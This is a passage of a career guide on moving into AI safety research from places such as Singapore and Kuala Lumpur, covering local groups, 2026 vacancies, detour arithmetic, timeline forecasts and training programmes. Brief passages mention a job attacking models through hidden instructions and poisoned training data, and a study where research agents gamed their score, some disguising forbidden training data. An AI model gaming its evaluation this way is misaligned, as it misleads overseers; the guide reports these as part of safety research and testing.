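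The conference data classes explainable AI separately from safety, so many papers like Lim's would not count towards the 8.3%. A student who joined the lab would learn to test explanations on real people. If the description of a S$2 million project in NUS's *External grants* is right that few explanation methods have been tested this way, this skill is rare. She would probably still have to choose safety questions herself.

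#### CHEEM

The guide's remaining suggestion was CHEEM, a programme on human-like and explainable machine learning at the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), Singapore's lead public research agency. The only evidence for it was one PhD student's comment to the author that it seemed the agency's most promising division for alignment. The guide gave no entry requirements for CHEEM or the Ubicomp Lab.

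A staff profile, A*STAR's *Puang En Yen*, shows that CHEEM existed in 2019, but it is unclear whether it still does. On 1 July 2026, A*STAR merged its institutes for information technology and high-performance computing into a new Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC). Older projects continue under the new institute's name. Before the merger, A*STAR's *Social & Cognitive Computing* described similar work on AI that learns about causes as people do, and A*STAR's *Machine Intellection* described tools for interpreting complex models. Programmes come and go faster than researchers do, so anyone using an old guide should look up where the people it names work now.

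### Safety jobs in Singapore in 2026

Singapore now has jobs that are explicitly about AI safety, whereas the guide could list only groups with some overlap. In April 2026, A*STAR's *Scientist, Computing & Intelligence, IAIC* (2026) advertised research posts covering adversarial robustness, interpretability and alignment. Applicants needed a PhD and a strong record of safety research, such as papers at ICML or NeurIPS. A job-board copy of what seems to be an earlier version, A*STAR's *Scientist / Senior Scientist (C&I), IHPC*, also asked for at least five years' experience.

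AI Singapore, the national AI programme, has advertised two posts connected with SEA-LION, its family of language models for Southeast Asia. Neither advertisement gives its posting date. One post, *AI Engineer (Safety)* at Nanyang Technological University, which hosts the programme, requires a PhD or equivalent experience, five to seven years of related work, and publications on safety. Candidates must also speak a Southeast Asian language besides English, because the job includes finding risks that tests written in English would miss. This requirement would give a strong engineer from Jakarta an advantage over most people in a hub such as Berkeley.

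The job board labels the other post, NTU's *AI Safety Research Associate (Computational Linguistics/Computer Science)*, as entry level. The work involves safety methods and evaluations for medical language models, and a master's degree is preferred but not required. But the university requires experience in safety or robustness and a record of safety publications. Few people have those at the start of a career, so even this job is for someone who has already spent time in a research group.

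Two other vacancies were open to people without safety publications. In June, A*STAR's *Principal Scientist, Computing & Intelligence, IAIC* (2026) offered a job in healthcare AI safety that included monitoring systems after release and building ways for clinicians to step in. It required a PhD, a strong record in machine learning and a strong interest in safety. Safety experience was an advantage but not a requirement, so a researcher with several years in medical imaging could apply without changing fields first.

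The Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which serves Singapore's home affairs ministry, did not ask for a doctorate. Its vacancy for a *Lead Engineer/Engineer, AI Safety and Security, AI R&D, xCyber*, which closed in April, required two to five years of experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The engineer would attack the ministry's models to find weak points, for example by hiding instructions in their inputs or corrupting their training data, and would build filters and monitors to protect them. The first contract lasts two years. 80,000 Hours believes strong software engineers can apply for junior roles in empirical safety research straight away, even without a background in machine learning. Of these five vacancies, the one at HTX is the closest to such a role, though it involves more engineering than research.

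Posts that offer training for AI safety research are often advertised under other names. Late in 2025, WING (2025), a language-technology group at NUS, was recruiting doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for work that included the social and ethical alignment of language models. CoSTA NUS Lab, which works on trustworthy AI and cognitive science, has advertised a fully funded PhD place for spring 2027. NUS's *Research Assistant (HCI, Human-AI Collaboration)* (2026) advertises a job helping to build explainable AI for people who work with robots at chemical spills and in search and rescue.

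Living nearby can help a candidate get such jobs. Zhang (2025) told a local mailing list in *Postdoctoral Fellow in AI and Human-Computer Interaction (HCI) at CivicTechLab in NUS* that candidates already in Singapore would have priority. The message went out in early November for a job that had to start by January, which left little time for anyone who needed a visa. It therefore makes sense for a newcomer to join the mailing lists of local researchers in her field well before she needs a job.

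For people who could not join any of the three groups, the guide suggested gaining general AI research experience at NUS, NTU, A*STAR or a technology company, then moving towards alignment later. Following that advice now requires more care. In September 2026, A*STAR's *Scientist, Centre for Frontier AI Research, IAIC* (2026) advertised a job building AI agents that plan over long periods, coordinate with other agents and improve themselves through experience. The work includes making agents more reliable, but it is mainly capabilities research. Someone worried about AI systems that act on their own might not want to spend four years making such systems more capable.

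Working for some companies can also damage a researcher's reputation. A reader of the guide pointed out that the United States had blacklisted SenseTime and Yitu, which the guide listed as possible employers, and accused them of aiding repression in Xinjiang.

### Whether near-term work reduces catastrophic risk

Many related-field groups study problems that matter now, such as biased medical software or robots that drop things. The Singapore guide says that research on "short term AI capabilities" could also have a large long-term effect, and cites three researchers in support. One of them, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, objected in the comments that he had never implied this.

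Shah was not sure what the phrase meant. If it meant problems that will arise soon and have nothing to do with existential risk, he thought working on them was better than nothing. But for someone whose main concern is the long-term future, he expected work aimed directly at existential risk to do "orders of magnitude" more good.

The author replied that the phrase was instead supposed to mean very powerful AI built with current techniques. Shah had earlier given a very rough 50% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and a 30–40% chance that it would use essentially current techniques. The author admitted that the cited articles did not support the original sentence and rewrote it. Shah, who worked on aligning systems of this kind, approved the new version and said it could be stronger, since he and many others think such work is valuable.

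So the two agreed that research on today's techniques can matter a great deal. But Shah never withdrew his view of near-term problems, and a project can use current techniques without being relevant to catastrophic risk. A neural network that grades acne from photographs is one example. A newcomer can ask whether a project's result would still be useful if the system were far more capable than the people supervising it. A method for checking that explanations are faithful might pass this test, but the acne grader would not.

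Some invented numbers show how much depends on Shah's estimate. "Orders of magnitude" means at least a factor of 100, so three years of near-term work would do at most as much good as about 11 days of work on existential risk. Suppose that spending those three years in a related-field group also raises someone's chance of a later 20-year career in alignment from 10% to 20%. On average, that adds two years of alignment work, so the 11 days hardly matter.

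This is the best reply to the objection for someone who cannot move, but it has limits. If she could have spent the same three years working directly on alignment, for example in a remote job, she would give up three years to gain two. And if the group never lets her change topic, her chance of an alignment career may not rise. People who give more weight to present harms than Shah does will also value the near-term work for its own sake.

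### Choosing between groups

If a related-field group is valuable mainly for what it leads to, the supervisor's freedom to change topics matters most. A contract can tie a whole group to one product. One A*STAR scientist lists an industry project to score acne alongside projects on robust systems for autonomous vehicles and the brittleness of computer vision. An applicant should ask who pays for the position, what they expect in return, and when the funding ends. She should also ask a current student privately whether anyone has recently worked on a question of their own.

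When a researcher chooses a local group, the group's topic matters less than whether she would use its methods in alignment research. For example, someone who has tested medical explanations on 200 nurses knows how to find out whether people can supervise a language model, even without having worked on one. To check the overlap, the researcher can pick a recent safety paper she wishes she had written and see how many of its steps the group could teach her.

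She should judge a group's publication record by whether its junior members get to lead papers. A famous professor's list of 300 papers is weak evidence that a second-year student would lead one. Several of the Singapore vacancies name conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ACL, so papers at these probably count with employers. A group that publishes good work only in robotics or medical journals may still suit her, but she should ask whether she could submit a paper to one of these conferences.

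The group needs only as much computing power as her research question requires. Experiments on people may need no special computers, while training a medium-sized language model needs many. Koh (2026), in *Singapore launches new AI supercomputer to boost climate, healthcare research*, reports that around 9,000 public researchers will be able to use Aspire 2B, the machine with the country's largest cluster of advanced Nvidia chips. With so many users, how much time a student in the group gets on the machine and how long she has to wait for it matter more than its size.

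A research group's outside collaborators can supply what the group lacks, especially a reference from someone safety employers know. The co-authors on the group's recent papers show whether it has such collaborators. If it doesn't, a researcher who joins the group may be able to make her own contacts through a local organisation such as the Singapore AI Safety Hub.

As an example of the test, suppose a software engineer in Kuala Lumpur has a master's degree but no publications. She wants to work on ways to restrict what AI agents can do, and two groups in the city have offered her a place.

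| | Vision group | Verification group |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to change topic | A carmaker funds the work and approves every topic until 2029 | Students choose their own topic after the first year |
| Methods | Making image recognition work in fog and glare | Proving that software in medical devices obeys its safety rules |
| Publications | Ten papers a year at the main AI conferences, often led by students | Two papers a year, at conferences that few AI employers follow |
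| Computing | 64 modern AI chips | Four chips, plus a share of the university's cluster |
| Outside collaborators | Only the carmaker's engineers | A former student who now does safety research in London |

She should probably join the verification group, even though the vision group is better known, publishes more and has far more computing power. Proofs about what software may do are close to the question she wants to study, and she can test restrictions on existing models without training one herself. The verification group's main weakness is its publications, and she can partly make up for it by planning a paper for an AI conference with the former student in London.

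The choice would be harder if she wanted to study robustness instead. The vision group's methods would then suit her, and its papers would help her get the kind of job that A*STAR advertised in April. But she would still need permission to apply those methods to something other than cars. She could ask for one day a week to work on attacks against language models, and have the professor and the carmaker confirm it in writing before she accepts. If they refuse, she would have to wait until 2029 to start the research she wants to do.

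## Building career capital and moving into alignment work

Suppose the engineer in Kuala Lumpur joins the verification group. She has a salary and experienced colleagues, but her job is to verify medical devices, and she wants to work on restricting AI agents. She needs to build career capital in the group and switch to that topic while the work still matters.

### What to gain from a related-field post

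Engineering skill is the easiest form of career capital to demonstrate. 80,000 Hours cites two tests from people who hired for safety teams. Google DeepMind's team said it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Both tests are several years old, and AI agents can now do much of this work, so a finished replication is weaker evidence of the applicant's skill. It helps to publish the reasoning too, such as why the applicant distrusted an original result and how they checked it.

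Research judgement takes longer to acquire. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of research leads have a PhD, and its main benefit is probably practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda. But a student gets this practice only if her supervisor lets her make decisions and live with the results. Her judgement becomes useful to an employer when she can point to a project that she chose, changed halfway through for a good reason, and finished.

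First-author papers are the usual evidence of that, and they don't have to be famous. 80,000 Hours thinks that getting into a top-20 doctoral programme in machine learning probably takes something like one first-author workshop paper and one third-author paper at a major conference. A short workshop paper that the engineer led may therefore be worth more to her than a place in the middle of a long author list.

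A reference from a local professor who has supervised the applicant for two years will count for a lot in a doctoral application, but safety employers will still want one from somebody they know.

Savings give the engineer time to move into alignment work. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, money for safety projects in poorer countries became scarce, and some people had moved on to other work by the time new grants arrived. If she lives on 4,000 ringgit a month, savings of 48,000 would let her wait a year for a grant or a better job.

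### Changing topic in steps

She can start with a side project she doesn't need permission for, such as giving an AI agent 50 ordinary office tasks, telling it to stay inside one folder, and counting how often it writes somewhere else. 80,000 Hours recommends getting feedback before spending more than about 100 hours on replicating papers, which is sensible for any side project. A remote mentored research programme can also provide feedback. If she finds the work dull after a month, she will have lost little time.

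Her next step is a paper that applies her group's method to a safety question. She could prove that the software around an agent blocks every attempt to write outside the folder, whatever the model outputs, and then measure how many of the 50 tasks the agent can still complete. Her supervisor is more likely to agree to this than to a project outside his expertise, because he knows how to judge the proof and the group gets an ordinary publication.

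He probably can't judge whether anyone who runs AI agents needs this guarantee. She needs an outside collaborator for that, and the group's former student in London is the obvious person to ask. 80,000 Hours notes that professors get a lot of unsolicited emails, that doctoral students and postdocs can be more responsive, and that it helps to mention specific work. She should write to the former student, with the results of the side project, before she settles the paper's design, because he might tell her that the real damage happens through network access and rarely through files. If he joins, they should agree that she will help plan the research, since juniors in remote teams otherwise tend to only run experiments.

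Once she has a paper and an informed reference, she can ask to make safety her main topic, or apply for a doctorate or a safety job elsewhere. Her group lets students choose their topic after the first year, so she may not have to leave. She should still consider leaving if nobody there can tell her when a safety question is bad.

Harold Soh moved partway into alignment work without relocating. His robotics group in Singapore now also works on forgetting in generative models. But he already ran a laboratory and could choose its topics.

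In another documented case, a researcher who had worked on the robustness of language models and had never lived near a hub moved across an ocean in 2024 to help run a safety group in Cambridge, England. A year later they were managing staff and programmes at a larger safety organisation. They had expected to return to research but found they preferred management. Their experience in a related field helped, but their career advanced quickly only after they moved and changed occupation.

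### When a detour is worth the time

Time spent on career capital is time not spent on safety research. Let *H* be the number of years, counted from today, in which a person's safety work would matter, and let *d* be the length of a detour that produces no safety work at all. If she starts safety research now and produces one unit a year, she produces *H* units. If she takes the detour first and then produces *m* units a year, she produces *m*(*H* − *d*). The detour pays only if

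m > H / (H − d)

A two-year detour has to double her later output if *H* is 4, but only has to raise it by about 11% if *H* is 20.

| Years in which the work matters | One-year detour | Two-year detour | Five-year detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 2 | Never pays |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.33 |

The rule assumes that the engineer could start safety research today, that each year of work is equally valuable, that her output rises as soon as the detour ends and then stays the same, and that she changes topic afterwards. The first assumption is false for many people. If no one would pay her to do safety research now, and she could manage only a few evenings a week, she gives up much less by taking the detour than the rule implies.

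Most detours include some safety work. If a person spends half of a two-year post on safety questions, as productively as she would have elsewhere, she loses one year instead of two. With four years left at the start of the post, the required factor falls from 2 to 1.5. This is a strong reason to prefer a supervisor who lets juniors do a side project in their first year.

80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about doctorates, which take four to six years. A PhD student can do useful work, most people spend the first years of any career learning the basics, and it is relatively easy to drop out if AI starts to advance faster than expected. The organisation therefore thinks fit with a particular PhD matters much more than when transformative AI will arrive. But it was considering the possibility that such AI would arrive by the end of the 2030s. If it is only four years away, a five-year doctorate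 would end too late for someone who plans to start safety work after graduating, however well the PhD suits them.

### How long the work will matter

Nobody knows *H*, and forecasts differ by decades. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

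In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts slightly and added a new method. It starts from uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies write software with AI than without it. If uplift is 1, AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. The wait for an automated coder is then

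T = D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

where *D* is the doubling time, *u* is uplift today and *U* is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo's estimates are 5 months, 2 and 20, which give about 21 months, or roughly May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the uplift, which is hard to measure. A study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. With 1.04, the same formula gives nearly 45 months, about two years longer.

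Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All three forecasters assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, *H* will be longer.

Opinion shifted again in November, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement, in 2027. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders cannot check how convincing it is.

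Other evidence suggests a slower pace. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, while real work is messy. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the well-known forecasts implied. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied.

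Other forecasts are much longer. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, both assuming that it arrives before 2100. Its definition is demanding, requiring the AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

A two-year detour starting in late 2026 would end after mid-2028, too late to be useful by that date. If *H* is mid-2030, the detour would have to multiply later output by 2.3 to make up for the two years spent, but if *H* is 2047, by only 1.1. These dates are rough stand-ins for *H*, because the forecasts concern different milestones. An automated coder would make much engineering skill redundant, but people might still need to choose safety questions and check the answers. It could also be too late to prevent some harms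 well before AI surpasses most professionals.

Someone who finds both views plausible can average them. If she thinks 4 years and 20 years are equally likely, she expects 12 years of work without a two-year detour and 10 with it, so the detour must raise her yearly output by 20% to break even. The longer scenario counts for more in that average because it contains more years. If she thinks four years of work in the short scenario would matter as much as twenty in the long one, the required increase is about 43%.

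The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it has no fallback in case automation takes longer. For the engineer, this makes a job where she can finish some safety work within a year and keep learning afterwards much more attractive than one that promises an excellent position in 2031.

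### Which skills AI agents leave to people

Her choice of skills matters because AI agents are taking over some faster than others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One, from a team that included researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when tables of data differ from what a model has learnt to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the underlying model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

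The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with only logistical help and a request to rewrite the text more clearly. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about the engineering had expected errors the agents could not resolve. But reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

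The agents failed at deciding what to do with their results. They started with ambitious ideas similar to the human authors', tested them on tiny or artificial datasets, and abandoned them too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. The reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but they listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

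Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model and software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Agents do far better when there is a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to train ten faults, including deception and flattery, out of small models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the score to plan its next attempt. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

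For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In another 30 runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

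The two studies are fairly consistent. Chen and colleagues had already chosen which faults to fix and how to measure them, whereas the agents in the other study had to decide what would count as an answer. Choosing the measures also took skill, because agents that optimised for a single benchmark did not find methods that worked more widely. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, let agents search for methods, and refine what the agents find.

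People also have to notice when a good score doesn't reflect a good method. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, but a few agents tried to disguise forbidden training data. In much of alignment research, no score would expose the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so both people and agents could miss systematic errors and become falsely confident that a system is safe.

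AI agents are bad news for juniors who do only technical tasks. A supervisor tends to give a newcomer clearly specified work, such as running an experiment that somebody else designed, because it is easy to explain and check. Agents are best at this kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy and cheap to check, agents can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as they can on METR's standard tests, up from an earlier expectation of about four times. A junior who spends three years on such tasks could end up with a skill that agents supply for a few dollars an hour and little practice in anything else.

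She can ask to make small decisions instead of waiting for a whole project. Before each experiment, she can write down which result would make her abandon the idea, and later compare her choice with her supervisor's. She can have an agent review her draft, pick the one criticism she thinks is fatal, and ask an experienced researcher whether she picked the right one. She can also build tests that agents lack, such as one for requests that mix Malay and English.

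Engineering is still worth learning, because it is hard for a newcomer to spot an agent's mistake in code she could not have written herself. Judgement may not stay scarce for long. In his part of the August forecast, Halstead mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one in these two studies, matched human experts at choosing promising research, at least on tasks with checkable answers. A newcomer should therefore use her judgement on real safety questions now rather than spend years perfecting it first.

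### People who never make the shift

The greatest danger of the local route is never moving into alignment work. Nobody appears to have counted how often this happens. A few people from poorer countries became convinced by arguments about AI safety, went abroad on fellowships to learn the skills, and ended up doing capabilities research at AI companies. These are only anecdotes, and it is not always clear whether a piece of work advances safety or capabilities. But they do show that people who intend to work on safety, and even move abroad to train for it, can still end up doing something else.

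The standard career advice adds to the risk. 80,000 Hours says the best way to become a good machine-learning engineer is to get a job as one, and the leading AI companies are probably the best places to do this. Because experts disagree about how harmful capabilities work is, 80,000 Hours suggests reading their views and discussing any particular job with its advisers before accepting.

Ordinary events can keep a person in the wrong job even when she still wants to do alignment work. Her team needs her for one more product release, then she gets a promotion, and then she takes on a mortgage that a research salary would not cover. The same thing happens less noticeably in a university group, when each paper leads naturally to another on the same subject.

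The timing rule can include the risk that she never changes topic. If that risk is one in three, the multiplier the detour must have on her output when she does change topic is one and a half times the earlier figure. For a two-year detour, the required multiplier rises from 2 to 3 when four years remain, and from about 1.1 to about 1.7 when twenty remain. With a long horizon, a modest chance of drifting away therefore matters much more than the two years spent on the detour.

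A fixed review date is the simplest safeguard. It works best if she sets the date and the conditions before she takes the job, because later she will be able to think of good reasons to stay. She should share both with someone outside the group, preferably a safety researcher who will ask about them. She should also keep her spending low enough to live on a research salary, and bring the review forward if her employer moves her to capabilities work or if new evidence about AI progress makes her plan too slow.

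The engineer in Kuala Lumpur might review her progress at the end of her first year, when her group lets students pick a topic. By then she wants to have finished the side project, drafted a safety paper, and held regular calls with the researcher in London. If she has done none of these because the medical work took all her time, she should ask her professor for a written commitment of one or two days a week for safety work. If he refuses, she should start applying elsewhere that month, even if he has just offered her a better job.

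## Remote programmes, part-time courses and short stays abroad

The engineer in Kuala Lumpur could work with a former student of her group who was in London. Many people have no such contact, and some have no suitable group nearby either, but they can meet experienced researchers through a programme. Some programmes pair newcomers with a mentor online, some teach a weekend course in the participants' own city, and some bring people together full time for about three months.

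### Remote mentoring through SPAR

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a part-time mentored research programme that runs online twice a year. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects lasting from mid-February to mid-May. The mentors included staff from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute.

SPAR applicants choose specific projects, and each mentor picks from the people who apply to work with them. Undergraduates, doctoral students and mid-career professionals are eligible. The programme does not require research experience, but a mentor may want a certain skill, such as knowledge of law or a particular programming tool.

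SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that, for autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR therefore recommends applying to as many projects as time allows.

This is sensible advice, but extra applications probably help less than the percentages suggest. Someone who writes eight good applications is likely to be keener than average, or to have skills that suit more projects. Even so, only a third of these applicants got in, whereas about half would have if each of their eight applications had been as likely to succeed as one of the first two. The choice of project also matters. The most popular received 249 applications and the least popular five, and SPAR marks the projects that currently have few.

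Competition has become much stiffer since then. Kairos (2026), the non-profit that runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. That is about one place for every 12 applications, compared with roughly one for every six in the spring, based on the 400 or more participants per round mentioned in Kairos' job advertisement *Head of SPAR*. Kairos thinks many of the new applications are weaker, so a strong applicant's chances have probably fallen by less than half.

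Once accepted, participants work in small teams for 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR's *Mentor*, a 2025 listing, describes the programme as volunteer work and requires a midway and a final report. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, each round ends with an online conference where participants present their results to staff from safety organisations. Most projects lead to a paper or preprint that participants co-author.

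Mentors do not have much time for each participant. In autumn 2025, Kairos had 309 participants from 55 countries working on 80 projects, or almost four participants per project. Mentors typically give 2 to 10 hours a week. Divided among four people, that is between half an hour and two and a half hours each, although each person gets more of the mentor's time if the team meets together. At the lower end, participants have to ask each other the small questions that a student in a laboratory would ask her supervisor. Before accepting a place, applicants may want to ask the mentor how many people will be on the team and how often they will meet.

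The total time is also short. Thirteen weeks at 5 hours a week is 65 hours. At 20 hours a week it is 260, or six and a half weeks of full-time work. Employers often consider even three months too short a test, so a single SPAR project will rarely produce a strong reference. But SPAR allows extensions, and many mentors and participants continue working together. A mentor who has worked with someone for nine months can tell an employer much more.

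Mentors propose the projects, so participants who want practice choosing research questions could propose the follow-up project or ask to design a later experiment.

SPAR is also hard to combine with a demanding job, because it does not normally pay participants. Kairos has said only that it might introduce stipends. Projects can apply for up to $30,000 for research costs such as computing, so participants should not have to pay for experiments themselves.

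### What SPAR's participants did afterwards

Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after joining one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for them, and staff then checked each case by hand. Kairos has trained more than 1,000 people, so the 80 are at most about 8% of them. The count includes people from other Kairos programmes besides SPAR, such as its support for university groups, so it does not give a success rate for SPAR. Some participants were still students or had finished too recently to find a job.

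Kairos counted only organisations that it considers committed to AI safety, and calls its estimate conservative. The estimate would probably leave out a participant who went back to a robotics group in Singapore and started working on alignment there, even though that would be a good result for someone on the local route.

It is also unclear how many of the 80 would have found safety jobs anyway. Kairos believes its programmes were the main reason a large fraction of them did, partly because many had not taken part in any other safety programme. BlueDot, which teaches introductory courses on AI safety, made a more detailed estimate for an earlier group of students. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 graduates, or 37% of everyone who took the course, were working on AI safety more or less full time. Eighteen of them were already doing so when the course began. BlueDot estimated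 that only 20 of the other 105 would not be working on AI safety without the course, though it thought it had helped the remaining 85 find good opportunities or do better work.

So the course was decisive for about one in five of those who entered the field, and for about 6% of all its students. The estimate relies on participants' survey answers and their career plans in 2022, so it could be too high or too low. A 6% chance of changing someone's career may still be worth a few hours a week, but it is much lower than 37%.

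Kairos also estimates that its best participants, roughly the top tenth at SPAR, now become useful in five to nine months, compared with the one to three years it used to assume. It attributes this mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which leads people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. The 45-year-old security engineer in Munich, who has a mortgage and two children, should not plan on becoming useful that quickly.

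To make good participants easier to find, Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database where organisations share information about people who have taken part in programmes or applied for jobs. Participants can see their own entries and opt out. The database could help people whom nobody in a hub has met, but employers who trust colleagues' recommendations most may give an entry little weight.

### Weekend research sprints

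Apart Research asks for much less time at the start. It runs weekend research competitions, called sprints or hackathons, which people can join online or at a local site. Teams have 48 hours to investigate a question and write a short report. Apart invites the most promising teams to a stage called the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning their idea into a research proposal. The best of these teams then get a fellowship of four to six months to produce a conference paper.

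By November 2025, more than 5,000 people had taken part in 45 sprints. Apart had supported 105 fellows, who had 22 peer-reviewed publications, and had counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. That is about one placement for every 170 participants, but Apart says it kept little data on people at local sites and has heard of other career changes among them. A fellowship is not always necessary, since one participant joined METR largely because of a sprint project.

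Beginners can do well at these events. In Bogotá, 33 people, most of whom had never done AI safety research, gathered at a rented house for one such sprint. The local teams won 4 of the 13 prizes and honourable mentions awarded among 216 reports. It helped that the organisers had reserved some of the prizes for Latin America, but three of the Bogotá reports also scored in the top 5% overall.

Sprints work less well for continuing research after the weekend. The Bogotá organiser found that participants wanted to carry on, but that a volunteer with a full-time job could not support them enough. Apart was also at full capacity in late 2025 and could not take on every qualified applicant. A sprint is therefore best as a short test of whether someone enjoys the work. Anyone who does should agree with their teammates on the next meeting before the weekend ends.

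### A weekend course in the home city

Many people need better technical skills before they can contribute to a research project. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches these skills in an intensive five-week course. In *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, Kyriacos argued that ARENA was out of reach for most talented people in Australia and New Zealand, because they would have to go abroad and take a long time off work. He proposed teaching the same material on Saturdays in their own cities.

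The first TARA course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. TARA received 46 applications and admitted 21 people without interviewing them. Each paid a A$150 deposit, and those who finished got A$165 back. Finishing meant attending at least 10 of the 14 weekly sessions and completing a project, which 19 people did.

Sessions ran from 9.30 to 5 and began with an hour's lecture. Participants then wrote code in pairs, with a different partner each week, while a teaching assistant helped them online. They studied for almost three and a half more hours during the week. One Saturday covered about as much as one day of ARENA. The whole ARENA curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, and TARA left out reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results). Participants spent the last three weeks on projects, such as adding a published test to a shared library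 or studying how a model plans ahead.

Participants finish with a piece of work to show employers, and they know other people in their city who are interested in AI safety. But they do not get extended supervision from an experienced researcher. Partners with very different skills also held some participants back. The organisers concluded that they had given too little help after the course and should have introduced participants to more researchers and organisations.

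The course cost A$899 per participant, but its organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants, and both venues were free. The same course would cost a good deal more in a city without such volunteers.

TARA has since expanded quickly. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* (Kyriacos, 2026) reports that the first course of the year had about 75 participants in six cities, with Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore joining the original two. For the second, TARA also considered Taipei, Hong Kong, Auckland, Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad, depending on demand. The course is free, but participants must live in one of its cities and attend in person. Someone four hours from Manila by bus cannot realistically take part, and neither can anyone in Africa, Europe or Latin America.

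Less demanding courses may achieve less. In Germany, AIS Collab ran an introduction to AI safety based on readings and discussion groups, and about half of its participants stayed engaged throughout. Its organisers suggested making exercises compulsory. TARA's deposit and weekly partners may explain why 90% of its participants finished, but it also selected people who were prepared to give up 14 Saturdays.

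### How much TARA's results prove

TARA (2026) reports that 60% of the 2025 graduates it was able to survey (9 of 15) found a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. Twenty-one people started and 19 graduated, so the true figure depends on what happened to the others.

| Group | If none of the missing people succeeded | If all of them did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 graduates | 47% | 68% |
| 21 people who started | 43% | 71% |

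The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, because people with good news have more reason to answer a survey. The group is also very small. Even if the 15 were a random sample of everyone who might take such a course, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%.

The 60% figure also combines very different results. TARA counts SPAR as a competitive fellowship, so a graduate who went on to an unpaid project for 5 hours a week could count as a success. At least three of the jobs that graduates found soon after the course were part-time. Kyriacos had originally aimed for more than half of participants to move into AI safety roles within 12 months. Because the 60% includes fellowships, it does not show whether TARA met that target. At the six-month follow-up, 29% had found a role.

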